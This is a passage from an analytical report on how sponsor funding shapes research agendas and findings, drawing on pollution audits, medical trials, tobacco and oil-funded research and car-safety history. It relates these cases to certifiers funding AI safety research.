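The finding also gives mixed support to the idea that certifiers steer AI safety research. Like the companies in Evans's account, a certifier might undervalue deep theory. But a certifier needs methods that give the same answer when different people use them, so it has reason to pay for the replication that Evans associated with governments. A testing service built on one surprising result would be hard to defend, even though a company looking for a new crop can profit from one.

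### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The cleanest experiment on auditors took place in factories in Gujarat, India, and it tested whether auditors told the truth. It did not test research agendas. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 473 industrial plants. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. The researchers randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system with four features:

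- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Plants in the existing system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the commonest type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably inventing readings. The results for airborne particles, measured near the end of the second year, show how they did it:

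| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent measurements | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the existing system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 23 percentage points, to roughly 5%. Reported pollution rose by about 0.10 standard deviations on average, and by 0.21 once Duflo and colleagues allowed for differences in actual pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so hiring more honest firms does not fully explain the improvement.

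Plants in the new system also emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the others about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Reports became noticeably more accurate when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people checking them.

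The Gujarat result makes it plausible that assurance firms respond to the interests of whoever pays them, but it gives no reason to think that academics would drop one research question for another. It is closest to an outcome effect in research, because the auditors had the same question under both systems and gave different answers.

One possible reform, modeled on the central pool, is for certifiers to pay into a common research fund and let an independent panel choose the projects. This would stop any one certifier from picking researchers who suited it. But if the contributors restricted the fund to research on test methods, the agenda effect would remain even if the panel were impartial.

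### From biology and factories to AI

Whether Myers's price for changing topic applies to AI depends partly on whether one uses the ratio or the dollar amount. A theorist with $50,000 a year would need another $150,000 to reach four times that amount, far less than the $1 million estimated for medical researchers. A group that trains large models could need much more than $1 million. The same certifier might therefore easily redirect the theorist but be unable to redirect the group, even if both were equally reluctant to change topic.

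Equipment could also make some changes of research topic easier in AI than in biology. A group can use the same computers to test a robot's vision system or to study whether a language model deceives people. Sponsors might gain influence by supplying computing time that a university couldn't otherwise afford, especially if they limited it to certain projects. Robots are more like laboratory instruments, because a group that has bought them and learned to use them has a reason to keep working with robots after the grant ends.

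Salaries complicate the comparison because many AI researchers can earn much more in industry. A grant that pays only an academic salary may do little to persuade someone with an industry offer to turn it down. Some people who do certifier-funded work might otherwise take a job at an AI company, where they might work on alignment, new products or something else. Their staying at a university therefore may or may not reduce the number of alignment researchers.

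Shared staff might also lower the price. Gautheron finds that physicists with more diverse social connections change their interests more, and that connections matter more for moves between distant areas. An engineer on secondment from a certifier could give an alignment researcher knowledge and contacts that would otherwise take years to acquire. That would make it easier to move the researcher into certification, but it could also help the engineer move into alignment.

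## Comparisons of industry-funded and other studies in medicine

In leading medical journals, trials with industry money are much more likely than other trials to test a drug, but about as likely to find that a treatment works. Researchers can make these comparisons because companies, governments and charities pay for work on the same diseases, and most journals ask authors to say who funded their work. Many comparisons have found differences by sponsor, some in the questions studied and some in the results. It is much less clear how often money changed what anyone chose to study.

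### Thirty-six studies of research agendas

Alice Fabbri, a pharmacy researcher, led a review of the evidence that corporate sponsors influence which questions scientists ask. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes it as a scoping review, which maps existing research without combining it into a single estimate.

Fabbri's team searched three databases (MEDLINE, Scopus and Embase) from their beginnings to September 2017, checked the reference lists of the studies they found, and asked experts for more. They accepted empirical studies and systematic reviews from any field and in any language. They left out opinion pieces, studies that looked only at methods, results or conclusions, and studies that did not separate industry money from other money. Thirty-six articles qualified:

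- Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor at one point in time. They showed that industry tends to favour work on products, processes or activities that companies can sell.
- Seven analysed internal documents from tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies. The documents describe strategies for building research agendas that would support the companies' policy positions and protect them in court.
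- Ten used surveys or interviews. Researchers with industry money tended to report a shift toward applied work, though their views on industry's role were mixed.

The 19 comparisons are the largest group, but they cannot show whether companies funded researchers who already studied the topics they preferred or led researchers to change topics, because they don't track what the same people studied before they were funded. The internal documents are better evidence of intent, since executives wrote down what they wanted the research to do. However, many such documents become public only through lawsuits, so they come disproportionately from companies that have been sued. The University of Sydney's account mentions tobacco, drug, food, mining, chemical and alcohol companies, but no certifiers.

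### What food companies and drug companies pay for

Fabbri said that food companies typically fund research on single nutrients instead of whole diets, because they can add a nutrient to a manufactured product and advertise it. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the review, made the same point at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). She noted that companies "do not profit directly from whole dietary patterns".

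Obesity trials give only modest support to the claim that industry funding shapes which questions researchers study. Of 24 trials with food-industry money, 16 (67%) changed people's intake of specific nutrients, compared with 44% of all 213 trials in the wider sample. When researchers compared the 24 with 127 trials that had other sponsors, the overall difference in which parts of the diet they studied could have been due to chance (P = 0.083). The difference in how many mentioned highly processed foods, 25% of the industry trials and 31% of the others, could also have been due to chance. The industry trials were clearly less likely to address behaviour, such as portion size and the timing of meals (P = 0.002). With only 24 industry trials, the comparison could easily have missed other real differences. Across all funding sources, only two of the 213 trials studied whole diets.

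Fabbri and others also looked at projects that food companies had listed themselves. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) reports that 40% of these projects concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed foods, a striking imbalance for an industry that sells processed food. Only two organisations, Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars, had published enough detail to analyse, so the percentages do not show how other funders divide their money.

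The contrast is much sharper in *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals*, which compared 136 trials with some industry funding and 220 with none. Some trials tested more than one treatment, so the percentages below refer to treatments.

| | Any industry funding (149 treatments) | No industry funding (262 treatments) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 77% | 44% |
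| Device | 9% | 2% |
| Procedure | 8% | 14% |
| Something else | 6% | 41% |
| Benefit on the trial's main outcome | 44% | 41% |

Drugs and devices, the two categories that manufacturers sell, make up 86% of the treatments in industry-funded trials and 45% in the others. Yet the two groups' success rates differ by only three percentage points, which could be chance. Industry-funded trials were also no more likely to rely on a surrogate endpoint, the kind of stand-in measure that misled cardiologists before CAST (57% did, compared with 66% of the other trials).

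One would expect this pattern if industry funding influenced which questions researchers study but not what they find. One would also expect it if drug companies pay for drug trials and leave other trials to other funders. Journals may also contribute to the similar success rates, since they could prefer striking results from any sponsor.

### One funder, two ways of choosing

Three American tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. A panel of scientists chose some of its projects, and tobacco executives awarded the others directly. This allows an unusual comparison between projects that had the same funders but were chosen by different people.

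*Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) found that projects chosen by tobacco executives were more likely than those chosen by scientists to concern second-hand smoke and to support the industry's position. The industry was also more likely to use the executives' projects to argue against limits on smoking in public places. Bero told the National Academies workshop that the scientists' projects covered such matters as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air.

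Both sets of projects had the same sponsor, so the difference must come from who chose them or from which proposals went to whom. But the panel didn't make the centre's agenda neutral. Barnes and Bero suggest that the panel's projects may also have served the industry, by lending it credibility and drawing attention to other pollutants. An impartial panel can choose the best proposal about carpets and still have no power to decide whether carpets are the right subject to study.

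### What sponsorship does to results

Fabbri's team excluded studies that dealt only with results. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, covers such studies for drugs and medical devices in its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The 2017 version includes 75 papers, each comparing many studies by sponsor.

| Industry-funded studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
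|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 other studies had a favourable result, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. (The National Academies' summary gives this as "about 30 times more likely", apparently a confusion of 30% with thirtyfold.) The evidence on harms is the closest to safety research, but it is also the weakest. Its interval runs from about a third fewer favourable findings to nearly three times as many, and Cochrane rates the evidence as very low quality.

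The industry-funded studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment, and they did about as well as other studies on the remaining standard checks. Cochrane concludes that an industry bias exists that those checks do not detect. The lower agreement between results and conclusions suggests that some of the bias enters when authors interpret their findings.

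### Disputes over the safety of two kinds of drug

In the mid-1990s, doctors were arguing about whether calcium-channel antagonists, a class of heart medicine, were safe. In *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) classified articles from the dispute by their position and asked their authors about financial ties to drug companies. The sample contained 70 articles, according to Times Higher Education.

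| Author's position on the drugs | Ties to a company that made them | Ties to any drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 96% | 100% |
| Neutral | 60% | 67% |
| Critical | 37% | 43% |

The second column shows that critics had fewer company ties of any kind, which makes it less certain that the first column reflects companies buying support for particular products. If it did, one might expect critics to have many ties to companies selling rival treatments. Companies may have sought out doctors who already thought well of their drugs, or doctors who work with industry may come to trust drugs in general. Stelfox and colleagues asked about ties and positions over the same period, so their figures cannot show which came first. The finding concerns what authors concluded about a question they were all already discussing, not how they came to discuss it.

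The second dispute is more informative about research questions. *Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (2007) examined 504 studies of inhaled steroids, 275 funded by the drug's manufacturer and 229 without drug-company funding. Only 34.5% of the manufacturer-funded studies found a statistically significant increase in side effects, compared with 65.1% of the others.

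That gap nearly disappeared when the analysis accounted for study design. The ratio between the two groups rose from 0.53 to 0.94, where 1 would mean no difference, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Manufacturers' studies more often had features, such as certain doses, that made side effects less likely to show up. So the two groups' findings differed mostly because they had run different tests. Similarly, if a funder pays for trials of a robot at walking pace, researchers will honestly find few injuries, but they will learn little about what happens at higher speeds.

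The choice of dose is partly an agenda effect and partly an outcome effect. Whether a low dose causes harm is a different question from whether a high dose does, but a reader who sees only that a study "found no significant side effects" will take this as a finding about the drug at any dose. There was also a clearer outcome effect, since among studies that found more side effects, authors funded by the manufacturer were 3.68 times as likely as other authors to call the drug safe.

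Drug companies can exploit the same ambiguity when they choose what to compare a drug with. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* analysed 319 trials from 2011 that compared treatments directly. Companies funded 182 of them, which enrolled 82% of all the patients. Only 23 of the 182 had two industry sponsors, and three were "truly antagonistic comparisons". Akl and Khamis cite a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of itself. A company that rarely pays to test its drug against a strong rival can collect a long record of favourable results without altering any data.

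### Sponsors choose researchers and topics

Most of these comparisons share a confounder, which is that sponsors choose whom and what to fund. The studies they pay for would therefore probably differ from the rest even if the money influenced no one. For example, a company may fund large trials only after a drug has done well in smaller ones, and a high success rate would then partly reflect good judgement about which drugs to test.

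Comparisons by sponsor are even less reliable for showing how funding affects research agendas. Suppose that 30 of 100 scientists test drugs and 70 study something else, and a company then takes over the funding of 20 drug testers from the government. All 20 of the company's scientists test drugs, compared with 10 of the other 80 (12.5%), even though nobody has changed topic. The field will shift toward drugs if the government spends the money it saved on more drug research, and away from drugs if it spends the money on the other 70 scientists' subjects. A comparison by sponsor would miss this shift because it leaves out how the government spent that money.

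*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, compares trials' outcomes only with those of others in the same meta-analysis, a study that pools trials of similar treatments for similar patients. This partly controls for differences in the questions trials ask. The database holds 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data, commercially funded trials still reported somewhat better results, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.90 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.96). For example, if trials without commercial funding found that a treatment cut the odds of dying to 0.80 of what they would otherwise be, commercially funded trials of the same treatment would on average put the figure at 0.72.

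Comparing trials on the same question cannot show how funding shapes research agendas, because it removes the differences in questions that an agenda study needs to explain. Researchers would instead have to follow the same people through a change in funding, as Babina and colleagues did, or compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them.

Better disclosure would at least help establish basic facts such as who paid, which 35% of the trials in Nejstgaard and colleagues' database did not report. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends that authors describe the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of a trial. But someone has usually decided what a trial is about before the team designs it. Bero has called for disclosure to also cover the sponsor's part in shaping the question.

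Recent work has paid more attention to what policies against funding bias say than to their effects. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025) accepts that industry funding biases both research agendas and results, and reviews 81 studies of policies to address this bias. Of these, 34 surveyed what the policies were, 19 checked whether people complied with disclosure rules and 16 checked the disclosures themselves.

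### The words in 95,415 papers

Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, tried to study the agenda of biomedicine as a whole instead of comparing sponsors. They argued that earlier surveys and interviews can miss outside influences that researchers don't notice in their own choices, and that studies of direct links, such as grants and contracts, miss indirect influence. For example, a university with a corporate sponsor may pass the sponsor's priorities on to collaborating universities that never took the company's money.

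If industry funding also influences what unfunded groups study, comparisons by sponsor can understate its effect on research agendas. Suppose a certifier's grant led one AI safety group to test robots, and a second group without a grant followed because the two often write papers together. The funded and unfunded groups would then look alike, and an analyst might conclude that the grant had no effect. The studies that Testoni and colleagues cite as finding no significant skew in academic agendas might also have missed this kind of indirect influence, though that possibility isn't evidence that it occurred.

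The team took 95,415 papers that appeared between 1999 and 2018 in the 30 health and biomedical journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. They first mapped which institutions published together, comparing the number of joint papers with the number one would expect from how often each institution collaborates:

expected joint papers = (A's total links × B's total links) / all links in the network

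If A has 1,000 links, B has 500 and the network has 100,000, one would expect five joint papers, so 40 would indicate an unusually close connection. The researchers then extracted the most common phrases from titles, abstracts and keywords, discarded generic ones such as "present study", and sorted the remaining 320 by subject.

Roche, Merck, Novartis, AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline were among the 200 most prominent institutions in the first decade, alongside leading universities. About 40% of the common phrases came from molecular biology, while 15% concerned cancer, 8% heart disease and only 1% the pathogens and carriers behind recent epidemics. Testoni and colleagues conclude that drug companies help set an agenda that favours drug treatment over research into the social and environmental causes of disease.

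The maps don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. They show that companies and universities publish together, but not which influenced the other. Drug companies might have steered universities toward molecular biology, or might have gone where academic biologists were already making progress. Governments also fund a great deal of cancer research. The analysis doesn't compare its results with a field or period in which companies were absent. It also covers only the most cited journals, where subjects such as tropical disease may be less common than in the field as a whole.

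A similar map of AI safety papers could show whether certifiers' partners hold central positions and which subjects they share with their co-authors. It would need dates to provide any evidence of steering, because readers would have to see whether the partners' subjects changed after the grants and whether their collaborators' subjects changed later.

### A certifier does not sell the drug

A drug company that funds a trial usually sells the product being tested, so it gains from a good result. A certifier that funds research on robot safety does not sell the robot, so Cochrane's figures are a poor guide to how certifiers' money would affect results. They would apply better to an AI company that evaluates its own model.

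But certifiers do sell their methods. A certifier that paid academics to study how reliably its own test predicts accidents would be in much the same position as a drug company with a new pill. As with drug studies, one could check whether the studies it funded rate the test more highly than other studies do, and whether they try the test on machines it was likely to handle well. A certifier might also favour the manufacturers that pay it, as the Gujarat auditors seem to have done.

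A drug company benefits most when people believe its product is safe, whereas a certifier has more to gain when people believe that uncertified products may be dangerous and that certification addresses the danger. But a certifier might be less enthusiastic about research suggesting that no available test can settle whether a system is safe.

Companies tend to pay for research connected with something they can sell. This is the simplest finding in Fabbri's review and the one that carries over best to AI assurance, though the preference could be weaker in a certifier. Any competitor can read a published test method and offer the same service, whereas a patent can keep rivals from copying a drug. A certifier interested only in profit might therefore do its research privately and give universities little.

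## Text analysis of energy centres funded by oil and gas companies

In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) report that university energy centres that take large donations from oil and gas companies write about natural gas more positively than other centres do. The founding director of one of those centres disputes almost every step of the study, arguing partly that the centre studies different subjects from the others. But the funding may have influenced which subjects the centre studies.

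### How to score a million sentences

Energy centres write reports for policymakers, mostly without the peer review that journals require. Almond and colleagues analysed 1,168,194 sentences from 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. The sentences came from 1,706 reports published between 2009 and 2020, according to Gizmodo's *How Oil & Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research*.

The team classified the centres by searching websites and reports for their main donors. Centres at Columbia University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford University had received especially large sums from the industry. The other 23 formed the comparison group, but many of them disclosed nothing about their funders, so some may also take oil money. If the money makes centres friendlier to gas, hidden donations in the comparison group would make the measured difference between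 the two groups too small.

The number of sentences also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Sentences from one centre share its editors, subjects and house style, so the study is closer to a comparison of three centres with 23 others than to one of a million independent observations.

The team scored the sentences with VADER, a program that its designers built for social media posts. VADER has a list of words with a positive or negative value for each. It adds up the values in a sentence, with adjustments for such things as negation, and converts the total, S, to a score between −1 and 1:

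score = S / √(S² + 15)

By the program's usual convention, a score of at least 0.05 is positive and a score of −0.05 or less is negative. Almond and colleagues reported four main results:

- The three funded centres wrote more positively about gas than about renewable sources such as wind and hydropower.
- Their sentences about gas were as positive as those of the American Gas Association and the American Gas Foundation, which exist to promote it.
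- At the other centres, solar and hydropower scored higher than gas.
- The funded centres' reports and tweets were more positive when they named companies that funded them.

None of this shows that money caused the difference, and the authors acknowledged as much in the original article.

### What the score measures

Jason Bordoff is the founding director of Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the three funded centres, and Geoffrey Heal is an economist at the same university. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, object first that VADER rates the mood of a whole sentence rather than its attitude to gas. When they tested it on the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas", it gave a score of 0.735, which is strongly positive.

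Another problem is that VADER almost certainly treats the word "natural" as positive. Its list gives "happy" a value of 2.7, but a score of 0.735 requires a total of about 4.2, which leaves 1.5 points for "natural". If "natural" is worth that much, a sentence that mentions natural gas and contains no other word on the list would score 0.36, which is clearly positive. This would explain why the study's data lists "Roughly half of buildings use natural gas for heating" as favourable. It doesn't explain why 16% of the Columbia centre's sentences about natural gas still came out as neutral.

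Scoring the word "natural" as positive would make gas look better than wind or solar at every centre, which weakens the finding that the funded centres prefer gas to renewables. But it poorly explains the gap between centres, because the word gets the same score at every centre.

Bordoff and Heal's second objection is that many of the extracts the study scored were not sentences. The study took 1,556 extracts mentioning natural gas from 87 of the Columbia centre's reports. About a third were page headers, footnotes, pieces of tables or fragments from two columns that the software had run together. VADER rated almost 80% of these as positive. The extract with the second-highest score was a footnote listing articles about Chinese gas imports. The third-highest opened with a quotation from Xi Jinping about making China "a happy people".

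These errors are embarrassing but account for little of the centre's high score. VADER rated 68% of the 1,556 extracts as positive. Excluding the defective third would lower that share to about 62%, by Bordoff and Heal's own figures.

The faulty extracts may be a bigger problem for the finding about named funders. One of them was an acknowledgements page, which scored 0.89 because its authors were thanking people. A centre that thanks donors in its reports, or event sponsors in its tweets, would score as friendly to those companies even if its research was harshly critical of them.

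### Relabelling one centre out of 26

Bordoff and Heal then gave the same 1,556 extracts to ChatGPT and asked about the sentiment toward natural gas in each.

| Rating of the Columbia centre's extracts | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

This is good evidence that VADER exaggerated how warmly the centre wrote about gas. But positive extracts still outnumber negative ones by more than two to one, and the original claim was about a difference between centres. Suppose VADER had rated 50% of another centre's extracts as positive. If ChatGPT cut that share to 24%, the gap would vanish. If it cut the share to 8%, Columbia's share would be three times as large as the other centre's, a higher ratio than VADER's scores gave. Bordoff and Heal relabelled only Columbia's extracts, so their figures cannot distinguish these cases.

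Bordoff goes further in *Statement to Columbia Committee on Research Funding from Fossil Fuel Companies*, saying that ChatGPT "finds no bias in our work". The test can't support that claim because nobody asked ChatGPT to compare the centre with anything.

ChatGPT's labels contain mistakes too. One extract says that American limits on foreign ownership reduce the value of nuclear plants but don't apply to solar, wind, gas and coal projects. ChatGPT labelled this negative toward gas, though most people would read it as neutral or mildly favourable. Running the same prompt on text from all 26 centres would now be cheap. The results would be more convincing if people also read a sample of the sentences without knowing which centre had written them.

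### Oil and wind

Bordoff and Heal point out in *Comments on Almond et al* that the less dependent centres wrote more favourably about oil than the funded centres did. One might expect the opposite if donations bought favourable coverage, because most oil and gas companies that support energy centres earn far more from oil than from gas. The less dependent centres also wrote more favourably about gas than about wind, which does not fit the claim that they prefer renewables. Bordoff adds that the Columbia centre scored lower than the less dependent centres on oil, coal, solar and hydropower, and higher only on gas and wind.

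A defender of the study could reply that friendly research on gas would have been more useful to the industry than friendly research on oil, because the industry had promoted gas as a cleaner "transition fuel" and had no similar argument for oil. That is plausible, but it is an explanation made to fit the result, and it doesn't explain the high score for wind. Taken together, the results seem to match donors' wishes less closely than the headline finding does.

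### A difference in subjects

Bordoff and Heal's most interesting objection is that the comparison group differs from the Columbia centre in subject matter. The Columbia centre studies markets, foreign policy and economic development as well as climate change, while many of the other centres, such as the Johns Hopkins Initiative for Sustainable Energy Policy, concentrate on sustainability. A report on the politics of a pipeline between Russia and China will discuss gas differently from a report on methane leaks. Harvard's Belfer Center, which covers subjects closer to Columbia's, was not included.

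Their other example, Russia's decision to cut gas exports to Europe after invading Ukraine, can't have affected the scores, because the reports in the study end in 2020. But the general point still holds. If different subjects explain the gap, Almond and colleagues have not found an outcome effect.

They may have found an agenda effect instead. A gas company has good reason to support a centre that studies gas markets and pipelines over one that studies emissions. If such donations help the centre grow, that would be selection, as in Holman and Bruner's model. But those subjects would also suit a centre in a school of international affairs that had no oil company funding.

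About 15% of the centre's revenue comes from oil and gas producers. Bordoff argues against any influence on the grounds that companies normally give the centre unrestricted gifts. The money enters a general pool, the centre promises no research in return, and its scholars choose their own topics. In 2021 Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs asked two energy professors from other universities to review the centre. After interviewing dozens of faculty and students, they reported "no concerns" about funders' influence on its research agendas, outputs and messages.

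That review is some evidence against redirection, since researchers would probably have noticed donors pressing them to change topic. It is much weaker evidence against selection, because a gas-market specialist hired partly thanks to a gas company's gift could honestly report complete freedom. Salaries are about two-thirds of the centre's budget, so unrestricted money helps determine how many specialists it can employ. An unrestricted gift from a certifier to a university group that already tested robots would have the same effect on that group's hiring.

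Comparing the dates of reports and gifts would help to separate these explanations. One could sort the centre's reports by subject and check whether its coverage of gas markets grew after large gifts, compared with coverage at similar centres such as Belfer. Sentiment scores would be of little use for this because they measure a report's tone rather than its subject.

### No ruling from Columbia

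Bordoff and Heal submitted a shorter version of their critique to *Nature Climate Change*, which had published the original study. Another version has been on SSRN, a site for working papers, since September 2025 (Bordoff and Heal, 2025, *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*). Almond, Du and Papp do not appear to have published a reply.

A Columbia committee on fossil fuel funding met Almond and Bordoff and read both sides' papers. In its report (Columbia University, 2026), the committee takes no position on the dispute over methods. It says only that the study illustrates the risk of bias, and of perceived bias, when fossil fuel companies provide significant funding.

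According to the committee, fossil fuel companies in recent years provided 0.1% of Columbia's sponsored research funding and about 3% of gifts for research and other academic work. Bordoff's centre received more of this money than every other part of the university combined. A small share of a university's budget can therefore matter a good deal to one group within it, as a certifier's grants could to a robotics laboratory.

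The committee also concluded that general gifts carry a greater risk of conflicts of interest than grants for particular projects. Columbia reviews each sponsored project for conflicts, and papers from the project usually name the sponsor. Columbia can't review a gift this way if nobody can trace it to a paper. So the arrangement that Bordoff presents as a protection also makes any influence harder to detect. Almond and colleagues found that only 23% of the three funded centres' reports explicitly acknowledged their funding.

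Some of the fossil fuel money at Columbia paid for work that is hard to describe as serving the industry. Companies funded extensive measurements of ocean carbon dioxide and basic climate modelling. They also paid for graduate students to study geology that might be useful to the companies. The committee decided against a ban and recommended that Bordoff's centre state prominently on its website that it receives fossil fuel funding.

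### Seven articles among 14,000

Few researchers have studied what oil and gas money does to universities. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) searched about 14,000 academic articles on research funding, bias and conflicts of interest across all industries, and found seven that dealt with fossil fuels. It also gathered investigations by campaigners and other groups outside universities, which covered the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

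Hiltner and colleagues conclude that universities are an established way for the industry to obstruct climate action. Seven articles are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and investigations by campaigners are likely to focus on the most troubling cases. They also conclude that universities' secrecy about their funders makes the subject hard to study. This is easier to accept, and Almond's team ran into the same problem when it tried to classify energy centres.

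Disclosed funding shows how common links between universities and companies are, but not what they change. The Australia Institute's *Fossil-fuelled universities* reports that 26 of Australia's 37 public universities take money from fossil fuel companies, which fund 24 research centres. One of these is the University of Queensland's Centre for Natural Gas. The centre's subject is clear without sentiment analysis. It is harder to tell whether its staff would otherwise have worked on solar panels, on gas with government money, or outside a university.

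Some later authors treat the finding about energy centres as settled, despite the limited evidence. *A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026) cites it for the statement that centres with fossil fuel backing often depict gas favourably, without mentioning the dispute over VADER. The paper's own study covered 39 policies from 32 leading British and American universities, and 50 news articles. The articles discussed the fossil fuel industry constantly, but only three of the policies named it. Because a single researcher coded the documents, the finer comparisons of themes are less reliable than the count of policies naming the industry, which is much easier to check.

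Most of the policies deal with transparency, integrity and conflicts of interest. These rules may help prevent funding from affecting a study's results, but they do not stop a sponsor from choosing its subject.

A few universities restrict which research fossil fuel companies can fund. Oxford accepts their money only if the work has no connection with extraction or is meant to speed the move to net-zero emissions, according to Ceccon and colleagues. Princeton announced in 2022 that it would refuse research money from 90 companies. Less than two years later, after the ban caused problems for its researchers, it began allowing those companies to fund "environmentally beneficial" projects, according to Columbia University. Under a rule like Princeton's, a company can still choose the subject, but only from those the university approves. A committee at Stanford University (2024) recommended against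 prohibiting fossil fuel funding, partly on grounds of academic freedom.

### BP and research on oil spills

Oil companies have also paid for research on the harm that oil does. In April 2010 a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and releasing oil into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. While the oil was still flowing, BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill. This money paid for the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, which made grants until 2020.

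A board of 20 scientists ran the programme. BP appointed half of them, and the other half came from the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five US Gulf states. Rita Colwell, a microbiologist who had led the US National Science Foundation, chaired the board. Outside scientists reviewed the proposals, the board chose which to fund, and researchers could publish without BP's approval. These rules separated the sponsor from the scientists much more than an ordinary company grant does.

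The programme had five themes:

- how currents carry and disperse oil and the chemicals used to treat it
- how oil changes and breaks down in the environment
- how spills affect wildlife and ecosystems, and how these recover
- better technology for detecting spills and cleaning them up
- effects on public health

All five themes concern oil that has already escaped. None covers the design of wells, the valves that should seal them or how drilling companies manage risk, which are the subjects that bear most directly on preventing another blowout. A second research programme did cover them, funded by the settlement of criminal charges against BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, over the disaster. The settlement terms gave the US National Academy of Sciences another $500 million to spend over 30 years on subjects including offshore drilling safety.

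Company money funded both programmes, but prosecutors helped set the terms of the second. The contrast shows how much the terms of funding can determine, even before a board meets, what will be studied, as they did for the tobacco industry's scientific panel on indoor air. It doesn't prove that BP wanted to avoid research on prevention, because BP had presented the first programme as a response to environmental damage.

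No evaluation seems to have tested how the Gulf initiative changed what scientists studied. The programme would suit such a test because a large sum arrived suddenly after an accident and ran out on a known date. Researchers could follow marine scientists at Gulf universities from several years before the spill to several years after 2020, and compare them with similar scientists elsewhere. That would show how many took up oil research, what work they dropped to do it, and whether they went back to their old subjects when BP's money ended.

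## Archives on car makers and road safety research

In 1965 American car makers gave the University of Michigan $10 million for a road safety institute, which later improved crash-test dummies and studied how cars handle. This counts against the claim that car makers' money kept academics studying careless drivers instead of dangerous cars. The records better fit the narrower claim that car makers paid for research that could improve cars, while centres with other backers made the comparisons that informed the public which cars were worse.

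### Ralph Nader's charge

Until the 1960s, American efforts to prevent road deaths concentrated on roads and drivers, according to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021), a Federal Highway Administration history. The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked this approach in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (November 1965), arguing that the car and insurance industries financed safety organisations as a cheap alternative to building safer vehicles. He criticised the President's Committee for Traffic Safety, most of whose members, he wrote, "know nothing whatever about traffic safety", and the National Safety Council, which ran slogans about careful driving across the country.

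Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that drivers would always make mistakes, so they needed a "second line of defense", a car that protected them in a crash.

The history of driver education partly supports his charge. Kelley (2004), in *Lessons for addressing obesity from the history of auto hazard control*, recounts that after the Second World War car companies lent high schools free cars for driving lessons, and that the companies and insurers supported the coursework. Researchers first evaluated the lessons systematically in the 1970s, and found that graduates had no fewer crashes and that the courses put teenagers on the road at a younger age. Kelley writes as an advocate of stricter vehicle regulation, and he does not show that the companies prevented an earlier evaluation.

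This money went to lessons and publicity, so it is weak evidence about university research. A shortage of research may not have been the main problem. A few doctors and engineers had argued for seat belts and less rigid steering columns since the 1930s, and in 1959 the future senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that people already knew how to make cars safer. According to Kelley, the companies opposed most of these changes.

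The companies did not always act alike. Ford promoted a model on its safety features in 1956, and the industry dropped safety from its advertising when the car did not sell. A later history of seat belts by the US government's Transportation Systems Center used Ford's campaign to examine the common belief that "safety doesn't sell". It also considered consumers' misconceptions and the lack of a seat belt standard. Either could have slowed the adoption of seat belts even if no company had steered research.

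### What a driver-only agenda leaves out

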